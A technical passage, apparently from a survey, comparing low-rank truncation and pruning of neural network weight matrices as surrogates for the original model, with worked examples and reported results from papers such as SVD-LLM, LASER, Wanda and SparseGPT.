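$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

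Truncating $W_K$ to rank one keeps its singular value of 3 and drops its 1, so the product keeps the 3 but loses the larger 10. Truncating $W_Q$ to rank one as well keeps its 10 and drops its 1. The product is then zero, and the attention head no longer distinguishes between positions. Truncating the original product instead keeps the 10 and drops the 3, which gives the best rank-one approximation of that product.

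The separate matrices are a poor guide because many pairs of matrices have the same product. Dividing the second row of $W_Q$ by 10 and multiplying the second row of $W_K$ by 10 leaves every score the same, but the entries of $W_K$ become 3 and 10, so truncating it keeps the other direction. A surrogate made from $W_K$ alone thus depends partly on how the product is split between the matrices, which has no effect on the original model's behaviour.

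Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025), in *KQ-SVD*, prove the corresponding result for the queries and keys that a model computes from text, rather than for its weights. The SVD of their product gives the best low-rank approximation of the scores, and truncating the keys alone is generally worse. Stacking queries and keys into one matrix and truncating the stack doesn't reliably help, because a rescaling can make it behave like truncating the keys alone. *AttSVD* (2026) points out that an SVD of the raw keys can waste rank on directions that attention never queries.

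How well truncation works also depends on whether the method uses calibration data. Wong and colleagues compressed the attention layers of MPT-7B, an open language model, by 20 percent and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Truncating the matrix products using only the weights gave 77.8. A method that truncates the key and value matrices separately, but uses calibration data, gave 8.7, and truncating the products with calibration data gave 8.1. On this model, using calibration data mattered far more than the choice between product and separate matrices. The larger MPT-30B showed the same order with smaller gaps (13.1, 7.0 and 6.7).

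The model already stores the product as two thin matrices, so truncating it to any rank below the attention head's dimension saves memory and adds no extra multiplication. But there may be no obvious rank at which to truncate it. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the singular values of queries and keys decay only moderately within the limit set by the head dimension.

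Many current models also cannot use a simple product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because their rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The attention score therefore contains $W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K$, with a different rotation $R_{i-j}$ for each distance, so no single matrix covers all distances. For such models, Wong and colleagues instead remove pairs of head dimensions, which they describe as a compromise. The value-output product $W_O W_V$ contains no rotation and can still be used.

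### Turning a convolution into a matrix

A convolution layer slides small filters over an image. Its weights have four indices (output channel, input channel, height and width), but SVD needs a matrix, which has two. *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues, 2025) flattens each output channel's filter into one row. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 by 3 filters becomes a 512 by 4,608 matrix, which multiplies image patches flattened in the same order. Truncating the matrix to rank $r$ replaces the layer with two convolutions. The first produces $r$ channels with 3 by 3 filters, and the second mixes those channels into 512 at each pixel. Together they need less storage than the original layer for any rank up to 460.

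Grouping the four indices differently gives the same weights different singular values. *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (Singh, Jahromi and Orús, 2024) compared several groupings in eight layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The singular values were fairly even, with few small ones, when output channels were on one side and everything else on the other, as in the flattening above. Several small values appeared when output channels were paired with filter width and input channels with filter height. Putting filter width alone on one side leaves only three singular values for a 3 by 3 filter, and dropping one of them hurt accuracy more. Whether a convolution has low rank therefore depends on the grouping. Runkel and colleagues' flattening is the natural one for a surrogate because its singular directions are input patches and output channels.

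### Setting the rank

A common rule sets the rank by the energy kept, which means the share of the squared norm. Lesens and colleagues choose the smallest $r$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge 1 - \epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rule selects rank one for the 2 by 2 example, so $(1,-1)$ is lost entirely. Squaring the singular values also makes the loss look small. Even if inputs are spread evenly across directions, losing 10 percent of the energy produces a typical output error of about 32 percent of the output's length, since $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$.

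The same rule can also be far too strict. When Singh and colleagues truncated single layers of ResNet-50 by output channel, removing up to half of a layer's norm had little effect on accuracy, especially in the deeper layers. In the networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, two of the eight layers had almost no norm even before truncation, because skip connections let information bypass them. Removing any percentage of such a layer has little effect, so the share of energy kept doesn't measure how much the layer matters. Singh and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how many individual answers changed.

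Another rule uses spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation for Neural Network Compression*, turn the singular values into shares $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and keep the smallest $r$ for which

$$-\sum_{i \le r} p_i \log p_i \;\ge\; \tau \Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr).$$

In the example, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The larger singular value contributes 0.216 to the entropy and the smaller one 0.347, so the rank-one version keeps 90 percent of the energy but only 38 percent of the entropy. A dominant direction can contribute less entropy than a weak one because $-p\log p$ is largest at $p \approx 0.37$ and falls above it. A fraction of the entropy is therefore hard to interpret as a fraction of anything the layer does. The evidence for the rule is also weak. In Cherukuri and Lala's tests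 on small image datasets, ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters after ordinary SVD, about the size of the uncompressed network, so the comparison does little to show which rule picks better ranks.

Entropy also gives a rule that needs no chosen threshold, which is to truncate each matrix to its effective rank. The effective rank is $e$ raised to the total entropy, or 1.75 in the example. It is 1 for a matrix of rank one and equals the full rank when all singular values are the same. Andriianov and colleagues found that truncating each matrix to its effective rank preserved the quality of one of their models, while lower ranks degraded it sharply. They had trained that model towards low rank, so it's unclear whether quality also drops sharply below the effective rank in ordinary models.

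The rank can also be chosen with a loss budget, which is based on the model's behaviour rather than the matrix's singular values. One fixes the acceptable increase in the model's loss on held-out text, say 4 percent, and lowers the rank until the surrogate reaches it. This requires running the model at every candidate rank, and the result depends on the text. A small percentage increase in loss can also mean a much larger one in perplexity. Andriianov and colleagues' smallest model had a loss of 3.11 nats before compression, and 4 percent of that is 0.12 nats, which raises perplexity by 13 percent. When the surrogate is supposed to be evidence about the original, a budget for token flips or total variation is better, since average loss, like perplexity, can hide changes in individual predictions.

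### When truncation costs little

Truncation does little harm when the dropped singular values are small and the inputs have only small components along their directions. Ordinary language models often don't meet the first condition. In *SMoA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the weight matrices of Llama-2-7B as numerically close to full rank, with long tails of singular values, and report signs that the model uses some of the tail directions. When Wong and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by 20, 40 and 60 percent, plain SVD gave perplexities two to three orders of magnitude higher than the best data-aware methods. Part of the reason is that a truncated matrix is stored as two factors, so even the 20 percent target requires removing 60 percent of the directions in this model's 4096 by 4096 attention matrices.

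Networks trained towards low rank lose much less accuracy when truncated. Runkel and colleagues added penalties during training, either on the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm) or on differences between neighbouring output channels. After SVD removed 70 percent of its parameters, with no fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 trained this way still classified up to 91 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. Without penalties or compression, the network scored about 94 percent.

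Spectral weight decay applies the nuclear-norm idea to language models. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight, and therefore every singular value, by the same small percentage at each training step, so the singular values' proportions don't change. Spectral weight decay instead subtracts the same amount from each singular value. In the 2 by 2 example, an exaggerated step of 1 would reduce the singular values from 6.71 and 2.24 to 5.71 and 1.24, raising the larger one's share of the energy from 90 to 95.5 percent. Over many steps, weak directions fade unless the training loss keeps restoring them. Computing an SVD at each step would be slow, so Andriianov and colleagues approximate the subtraction with a few matrix multiplications.

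The experiments trained models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters. In the 257-million model, one setting cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.1 percent. With a 4 percent loss budget, truncation could remove 47 percent of the parameters from the 500-million model trained with spectral weight decay, compared with 12 percent under ordinary weight decay. The corresponding speedups were 1.18 times and 1.01 times.

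Those figures come from SVD-LLM, a data-aware method, but plain truncation also worked fairly well on a model trained this way. Truncation made the 124-million-parameter model 1.43 times smaller and raised the loss from 3.113 to 3.149, while SVD-LLM raised it to 3.133 at nearly the same size. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model scored only 30 percent on one of them, HellaSwag, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent.

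Andriianov and colleagues left the token embeddings and the output head whole. Spectral weight decay had little effect on the ranks of these matrices, and truncating them even to their effective ranks sharply degraded the model. In these models the embeddings and the output head share one matrix, so truncating it damages both the input and the output. The harm probably arises because the matrix needs a distinguishable row for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the rows of a low-rank version can differ in only a few directions. For a surrogate, it is safer by default to truncate the matrices inside the network and leave the embeddings and output head unchanged.

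Spectral weight decay is of limited help with a model that is already trained. When Andriianov and colleagues applied it for 1,000 steps to a trained 124-million-parameter model, the effective rank fell by only 16 percent and the loss rose by 2.5 percent. It also worked poorly with Muon, a newer training algorithm, where lower rank came with a steep rise in loss. Someone studying an ordinary language model therefore can't use it to make truncation harmless. They could train a second model with spectral weight decay, and that model would truncate well, but a surrogate of it would not be evidence about the original model.

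## Choosing which singular directions to keep

Ranking directions by singular value makes sense if the small singular values are mostly noise, but it ignores how much the inputs vary along each direction. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three independent inputs with mean zero and variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 100. Each singular direction is a single input, so dropping it adds the squared singular value times that input's variance to the expected squared output error:

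| Singular value dropped | Input variance | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Truncating to rank two with plain SVD drops the third direction, which is the worst choice because it loses 98.8 percent of the output's variance. Dropping the second direction instead would lose 0.2 percent.

### Whitening the inputs

Data-aware truncation looks for the matrix $W'$ of rank $r$ that changes the layer's outputs least on calibration data. Let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the calibration inputs, and let $S$ be any matrix with $SS^\top = C$. The average squared output error is then

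$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W'x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\bigl[(W-W')\,C\,(W-W')^\top\bigr] = \|WS - W'S\|_F^2 .$$

By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best choice for $W'S$ is the truncated SVD of $WS$, so $W' = (WS)_r S^{-1}$. In the example, the diagonal of $S$ is 0.1, 0.1 and 10, and the diagonal of $WS$ is 1, 0.5 and 10. Truncating $WS$ to rank two drops the 0.5, whose square is the 0.25 in the table. The method is called whitening because the components of $S^{-1}x$ are uncorrelated and have the same average square. If the calibration inputs have no component along some direction, $S$ has no inverse, so *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the diagonal of $C$.

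An earlier method, ASVD, aimed to minimise this output error in large language models. It rescales each input by its average absolute size, which ignores correlations, so it generally misses the minimum. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced that rescaling with whitening, which reaches the minimum on the calibration data. Suppose $W$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and its two inputs have the same average absolute size, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. ASVD scales both inputs equally, so the singular values tie and don't determine which direction to keep. Whitening gives squared singular values of 1.99 and 0.01. Keeping the larger one produces a rank-one matrix that outputs the average of the two inputs in both positions and loses half a percent of the output's variance.

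In whitened truncation, the formula for $W'$ simplifies to $U_r U_r^\top W$, where the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ leading output directions of $WS$. The surrogate layer computes the original output and keeps only the part along the $r$ directions where outputs are largest on the calibration text. These directions depend on both the layer and that text.

Wang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B, compressed by 20 percent, show how much this matters. They calibrated on 256 samples from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity both there and on C4, a collection of web pages:

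| Method | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 7.34 |
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 18,800 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 1,727 | 1,511 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 15.93 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 15.84 |

SVD-LLM raised perplexity by 40 percent on WikiText-2, the source of its calibration text, and clearly beat ASVD there. On web pages, it more than doubled perplexity and performed almost the same as ASVD. Someone who tested the compressed model only on WikiText-2 would greatly overestimate how closely it matches the original on other text.

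Plain SVD did less damage to larger LLaMA models. At 20 percent compression, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 946 for the 13-billion-parameter model, 54 for the 30-billion model and 11.3 for the 65-billion model. Larger models may have more singular directions that can be removed with little harm, but a few models from one family aren't enough evidence to be sure.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the loss

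Whitening treats all output errors as equally harmful. If later layers didn't use the third output in the diagonal example, dropping the third direction would still add 100 to the squared output error, but it wouldn't change the model's predictions.

Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, try to account for this by weighting the error in each entry of the matrix:

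$$\min_{W'} \sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,(W_{ij} - W'_{ij})^2 .$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$, averaged over the training data. It estimates the Fisher information, which gives Fisher-weighted SVD its name. The reasoning is that a well-trained model's average gradient is close to zero, so the loss grows roughly with the square of a small weight change, and the average squared gradient approximates how steeply it grows.

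When each entry of $W$ has its own importance, the problem generally has no closed-form solution. Hsu and colleagues therefore give all the weights that multiply the same input one shared importance, the sum of their individual values. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the square roots of these sums, the solution is $W' = (WD)_r D^{-1}$, which is whitening with $D$ in place of $S$.

This shortcut loses much of the information the Fisher weights were supposed to add. For a single input, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to output $i$. Summing the squares over all outputs gives $x_j^2 \sum_i g_i^2$, which no longer distinguishes outputs that matter from those that don't. In the example, the third input would keep its high importance even if later layers ignored the third output, because the input's large size still multiplies the sensitivity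 of the other two outputs. Like ASVD, a diagonal $D$ also misses correlations between inputs. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) calls the shared importance a strong assumption and reports more accurate solutions when each parameter has its own weight.

Even in this crude form, Fisher weighting helped on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the rank in its transformer layers. Averaged over seven language tasks, the original model scored 84.1, plain SVD 42.9 and Fisher-weighted SVD 59.4. Fine-tuning after truncation raised plain SVD to 80.1 and Fisher-weighted SVD to 82.2, narrowing the gap from 16.5 points to 2.1. Comparing two rankings only after fine-tuning therefore hides most of the difference between them. On LLaMA-7B, however, the Fisher-weighted copy was useless, with a perplexity of 1,727.

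### Removing a tenth of the directions at a time

Removing only the small singular values is a direct test of whether they are noise. Hsu and colleagues experimented on a BERT model fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are. They sorted each layer's singular values by size into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the smallest tenth hurt performance about as much as removing the second-largest tenth.

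Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, repeated the test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one matrix type at a time. They removed one tenth of the singular values from every matrix of that type, such as every query matrix, and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth always did the most harm. For the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did steadily less harm, as the usual assumption predicts. In the up and down projections of the MLPs, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

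Their explanation starts from the singular values of large untrained, random matrices, which fall within limits that depend on the matrix's shape. In units of a common scale, the range is 0 to 2 for a square matrix and 0.5 to 1.5 for an MLP matrix four times as long as it is wide. Training can therefore push a singular value below the random range in an MLP matrix, but not in a square one. Staats and colleagues found such values in Pythia's up and down projections. The corresponding input directions also lined up unusually well with the principal directions of the layer's inputs, which suggests that training had shaped them. This differs somewhat from the diagonal example, because the alignment measure uses the best-matching principal direction even if the inputs barely vary along it.

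Staats and colleagues also tested when small singular values become important. When they removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning instead. They conclude that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. But in the first case fine-tuning could also repair the damage, so the comparison doesn't show that those directions were unimportant beforehand. Their Pythia result is evidence against this conclusion, since that model had no task-specific fine-tuning.

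### Small changes that decide the next token

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) summarises the published version of Staats and colleagues' work in much the same terms. Xu studies the unembedding, the last matrix of a language model. Only softmax follows it, so no later layer can compensate for a change or amplify it.

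Xu measures each change to the final hidden state in two ways. Logit distance is the sum of the squared changes in the logits, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens. Prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. If $\Delta z_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<u} (\Delta z_t - \Delta z_u)^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<u} p_t\, p_u\, (\Delta z_t - \Delta z_u)^2 .$$

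Logit distance $D$ weights every pair of tokens equally, although in a vocabulary of 50,000 nearly all pairs consist of tokens with almost no chance of coming next. KL weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends mostly on the few plausible tokens.

Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", with the probability split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 gives a logit distance of 0.5 and changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent. Raising both logits by 5 gives a logit distance of about 50 but barely changes the probabilities, because the two tokens already hold all the probability.

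Like logit distance, the singular values of the unembedding ignore how often each token is used. A squared singular value is the sum of the squared projections of every token's row onto a direction, so a rare symbol counts as much as "the". A direction that separates a few common words but barely changes the other tokens' logits therefore gets a small singular value, even if the model's choice between those words often depends on it.

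To test this, Xu used ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. Xu divided the singular directions of the unembedding into twenty bands and replaced the hidden state's component in one band with its average over 512 of the documents. Xu then measured the effect on the other 1,024 documents and compared it with the effect of random changes of the same length.

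In every model, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did, but their effects on the prediction and the loss were several times as large. They replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for random changes. The cause appears to be the one in the "cup" and "glass" example. In the difference between the unembedding rows of the two leading tokens, the bottom band accounts for several times the 5 percent of squared length expected by chance. Most of this is common to frequent tokens, and a smaller part is specific to the two candidates in a given context. When Xu raised the softmax temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens, the excess effect disappeared.

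"Disproportionately" in the title means relative to how far the logits move. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band, so the bottom band isn't the most important overall. In the median document, removing the bottom band raised the loss about as much as a random change did, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess over that.

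Xu then truncated the unembedding by 5, 10 and 20 percent of its rank, without retraining, and compared three rankings with a random choice of directions. The Fisher ranking estimates how much KL each direction's removal would cause on the calibration documents, using the model's own probabilities. Whitening works as in SVD-LLM and can choose any subspace, including ones that mix several singular directions. These are the results at 20 percent:

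| Directions removed | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | 0.11 to 1.24 nats higher than random |
| Smallest expected Fisher term | 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than random |
| Chosen by whitening | From 0.02 nats higher to 0.17 lower than the Fisher ranking |

An increase of 1.24 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3.5. Ranking by singular value did worse than random in all ten models at 5, 10 and 20 percent of the rank. The Fisher ranking beat random in all ten at 10 and 20 percent, but at 5 percent its advantage was too small to establish in three models. Whitening did better than the Fisher ranking in eight models at 5 and 10 percent and in nine at 20 percent, although it does not use token probabilities. Much of the harm from the singular-value ranking must therefore come from ignoring how the hidden states vary. Xu found that in the two layers before the end, the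 states vary more than average along the bottom band, as the inputs do along the third direction of the diagonal example.

Xu's study covers one matrix, models of up to 8 billion parameters and short stretches of text and code. Replacing part of a hidden state with its average can also produce states the model would never reach by itself. Two earlier studies that Xu cites seem to disagree with the result. Hu and colleagues (2026) developed HARP, a method for detecting false statements that removes the bottom 5 percent of the unembedding's directions, and they report that the top tokens keep their rankings. Joshi and colleagues (2025) found task accuracy largely unchanged after removing 5 to 15 percent. When Xu applied HARP's removal to Llama-3.1-8B, the original's top token stayed first in 47 percent of documents, compared with 68 percent after random removals of the same length. HARP used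 different prompts and a different scoring method, which may explain part of the gap. Joshi and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with Xu's, since accuracy can stay level while many individual predictions change.

### When removing small directions raises accuracy

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that removing small singular values can improve a model's answers. Their method, LASER, truncates a single matrix in a single layer, often by more than 90 percent, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. To choose the matrix and the rank, they tried many combinations on 20 percent of a dataset and tested the best one on the other 80 percent. Some of the largest gains were these:

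| Model and task | Original accuracy | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, facts from CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-J, gender from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, epistemic reasoning | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Many other gains were only a few points, and GPT-J lost 0.1 points on the harder questions of HotPotQA. Truncating MLP matrices in later layers produced most of the improvements, while truncating those in early layers did harm. On CounterFact, truncation mainly corrected facts that were rare in the training data. The original model often answered those questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the matrix, the model tended to give a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the large and small components support conflicting answers, and that removing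 the small ones resolves this conflict.

An approximation that is more accurate than the original model must answer some questions differently, as did the simplified transformer that beat its original in Friedman and colleagues' tests. Accuracy on the gender task rose by 26.6 points, so a researcher who used the copy to predict GPT-J's answers would be wrong at least 26.6 percent of the time. Loss on the same task rose from 3.86 to 4.20, even though accuracy improved.

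Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, made LASER's search much faster. They start from the derivative of the loss with respect to each singular value,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i ,$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix. They compute it on 100 examples, pick the few matrices whose small singular values score highest for removal, and test truncated versions of those. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncate every block separately. With eight blocks of rank 10, the result can have rank 80, so it is less simple than the block ranks suggest.

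On GPT-J, the fast search raised average accuracy over eight datasets by 9.2 points, compared with 8.2 for LASER, and took about one fiftieth of the computation. The headline gain of 24.6 points over LASER comes from a slower, full search with row blocks on the epistemic reasoning task, where accuracy rose from 38.3 to 62.9 percent. But ordinary LASER reached 62.6 percent on that task when its settings were chosen on 100 random examples instead of the first fifth of the data. Sreeram and colleagues describe the task's dataset as small and noisy. Across the other seven datasets, the row blocks added only 0.6 points on average.

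Their written rule for reading the derivative is also odd, because it makes a strongly negative derivative a reason to remove a direction. A negative derivative means that a larger singular value would lower the loss, so the direction is useful, and Abbasi and colleagues interpret it that way. The code may define the gradient with the opposite sign. The reported accuracies don't depend on which sign the code uses, because they come from tests of the truncated copies.

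Such tests are necessary because derivatives don't reliably predict the effect of large changes. In one experiment, Abbasi and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by 40 percent by always removing the components whose removal was predicted to lower the loss most. Perplexity rose to about 370,000. When they instead chose components so that predicted increases and decreases in loss balanced, perplexity was 11.4.

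### Why both findings can hold

Staats and colleagues, like Xu, measured average performance on ordinary text, while LASER's gains are in accuracy on particular tasks. LASER also did slight harm on ordinary text, raising GPT-J's perplexity on the Pile, the model's training data, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. The small components that Sharma and colleagues removed therefore helped general prediction a little, even though they interfered with recall of some rare facts.

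LASER also reports the best of many attempts. Sreeram and colleagues count 28 layers, two MLP matrices per layer and nine degrees of truncation, so a full search on GPT-J compares 504 truncated copies of the model. Testing the best copy on held-out questions makes its gain credible for that task, but gives little information about the other 503, many of which did worse than the original. In contrast, Staats and colleagues removed the same tenth of the singular directions from every matrix of one type, and Xu tested a matrix that LASER does not change.

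Fine-tuning may also explain some of the disagreement. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT before removing anything, while Sharma and colleagues used pretrained models without fine-tuning them. Staats and colleagues think this difference is the main explanation, although their Pythia result means it can't be the only one.

### What speaks for each ranking

Ranking directions by singular value needs no data and gives the same directions every time, so it suits claims about the matrix itself, such as how much of its norm lies in the top ten directions. But it is usually a poor way to choose directions for a copy that should behave like the original model.

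Whitening has the best evidence for that purpose. It minimises the layer's output error on the calibration text, needs no gradients, and beat plain SVD by a wide margin both inside LLaMA-7B and at the unembedding. Its weakness is that it depends on the calibration text, so that text should resemble the inputs the eventual claim is about, and the test should include text from another source.

A Fisher ranking has a better objective in principle, because it can ignore output errors that don't affect the prediction. Hsu and colleagues use gradients of the task loss, which depends on the correct answers, so their weights protect performance on the task. Xu uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns, so the ranking protects the original's predictions, including its mistakes. Xu's version is the right choice when the surrogate is supposed to be evidence about the original. However, at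 the unembedding it gained nothing over whitening in most models, and inside the network, exact Fisher weights for every pair of entries require too much computation.

LASER chooses which singular directions to keep by task accuracy. Selecting by accuracy makes sense only when the goal is to improve the model, because it favors approximations that correct the original model's errors.

Truncation by any ranking is worth comparing with random truncation to the same rank. Xu's singular-value truncations had worse losses than random ones, even though they moved the logits less in almost every model. A comparison of logits alone would have made them look like the safer choice.

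## Pruning a weight matrix to its most important entries

In its simplest form, top-k pruning keeps only the $k$ entries of a matrix with the largest absolute values, setting the rest to zero. Truncated SVD instead reduces the matrix to a few directions, but usually leaves all its entries nonzero.

No other matrix with at most $k$ nonzero entries has a smaller squared error. The squared error is a sum with one term per entry. A kept entry adds nothing if it keeps its original value, and an entry set to zero adds its own square, so the sum is smallest when the removed entries are the smallest ones. In the matrix from the section on truncation,

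$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

keeping two entries removes the 3 and leaves a squared error of 9. Keeping three entries is exact, because the fourth is already zero.

Like the Eckart-Young theorem, this guarantee applies to the matrix, not to its outputs. With two entries left, the matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(0,9)$ instead of $(3,9)$, and its first output is zero for every input.

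Pruning and truncation suit different matrices. The 100 by 100 identity matrix has only 100 nonzero entries, so pruning to $k = 100$ reproduces it exactly. But its singular values are all 1, so truncating it to rank 10 loses 90 percent of the squared norm. A 100 by 100 matrix of ones has rank one, so truncation reproduces it with 200 numbers, while keeping 200 of its entries loses 98 percent of the squared norm. Pruning works well when each output depends on few inputs, and truncation works well when all the outputs depend on the same few combinations of inputs. A matrix that pruning approximates badly may therefore still be close to low rank.

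### Scoring a weight by the damage its removal does

Take a single output $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ with weights 1, 2 and 3. All three inputs average zero. The first and third have a correlation of 0.9, and the second is unrelated to both. The table gives the average squared error that removing each weight adds to the output:

| Weight | Average squared input | Error if the other weights stay fixed | Error if the other weights adjust |
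|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 19 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.71 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 1, which is the worst choice in both error columns.

Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiplies each weight's size by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over the calibration data. The squared score is proportional to the error in the third column, so Wanda removes the weight of 2.

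Yann LeCun and colleagues were already scoring weights by their effect in 1989, when they introduced optimal brain damage. The method estimates the rise in training loss from setting a weight $w_m$ to zero as $\tfrac12 h_{mm} w_m^2$, where $h_{mm}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The estimate assumes that training has brought the first derivative to zero, and it ignores interactions between weights. The same formula gives the square of Wanda's score when a layer's squared output error replaces the training loss. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of optimal brain damage for individual layers.

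Optimal brain surgeon, from the early 1990s, includes the interactions. It asks what the removal would cost if all the other weights could change to make up for it. For a layer's output error, let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the calibration inputs, as in whitening. The best change to the weights, $\delta$, and the error $\varepsilon_m$ that remains are

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[C^{-1}]_{mm}}\, C^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[C^{-1}]_{mm}} .$$

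In the example, this rule removes the largest weight, which is the 3 on the third input. The third input is on average 0.09 times the first, so raising the first weight from 1 to 1.27 makes up for most of the lost output and reduces the error from 9 to 1.71.

Another weakness of magnitude as a score is that doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights out of it can change which weights are smallest, even though the network's outputs stay the same. Wanda avoids this problem if it compares weights only within a row. Doubling the weights into the neuron doubles every score in its row, so their order stays the same. In the next matrix, the halved weights multiply doubled inputs, so their scores don't change.

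Input sizes vary a great deal in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that once models reached around 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the hidden state were about 100 times larger than typical ones. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 percent to 46.9 percent with magnitude pruning and to 54.2 percent with Wanda.

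Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, score weights by how much an input varies instead of how large it is. Their score, Wisp, replaces $\|X_j\|_2$ with the size of the differences in input $j$ between pairs of calibration tokens. If an input is always close to 10, Wanda gives its weights high scores, but Wisp gives them low scores because removing one shifts a neuron's output by nearly the same amount for every token. Such a shift can still do harm if it pushes a neuron across the threshold of its nonlinearity. Wisp gave lower perplexity than Wanda on Llama 2 models at every tested sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) from 50 to 75 percent. In a related method that also adjusts weights, Kong and colleagues keep a small share of the ordinary criterion because preserving differences alone can be unstable.

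### When the surviving weights change

SparseGPT applies optimal brain surgeon to language models. It processes a matrix one column at a time, fixes each column once it is done, and corrects the error by changing only the columns further to the right (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026, *SpenseGPT*). This saves much computation but makes the result depend on the order of the columns. In the example, SparseGPT has already fixed the first weight by the time it reaches the third, so the first weight cannot rise to 1.27, and removing the weight of 3 would cause the full error of 9.

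The adjustment makes a surrogate less informative about the original model. In the example, the adjusted surrogate has a weight of 1.27 on the first input and zero on the third. Someone reading these weights would conclude that the third input doesn't matter, although the original gives that input its largest weight. The extra 0.27 is also correct only while the correlation holds. For example, if the third input is 1 and the others are 0, the original outputs 3 and the surrogate outputs 0.

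Sun and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Wanda does not change the surviving weights, which suggests to them that language models contain "exact" sparse sub-networks. *SparseGPT* (2023) claims only that sparse models exist in the "neighborhood" of the original. If a Wanda surrogate passes a test, the surviving weights, at their original values, are enough to produce the tested behaviour. If a SparseGPT surrogate passes, the result supports a weaker claim, because its weights were partly fitted to the calibration data.

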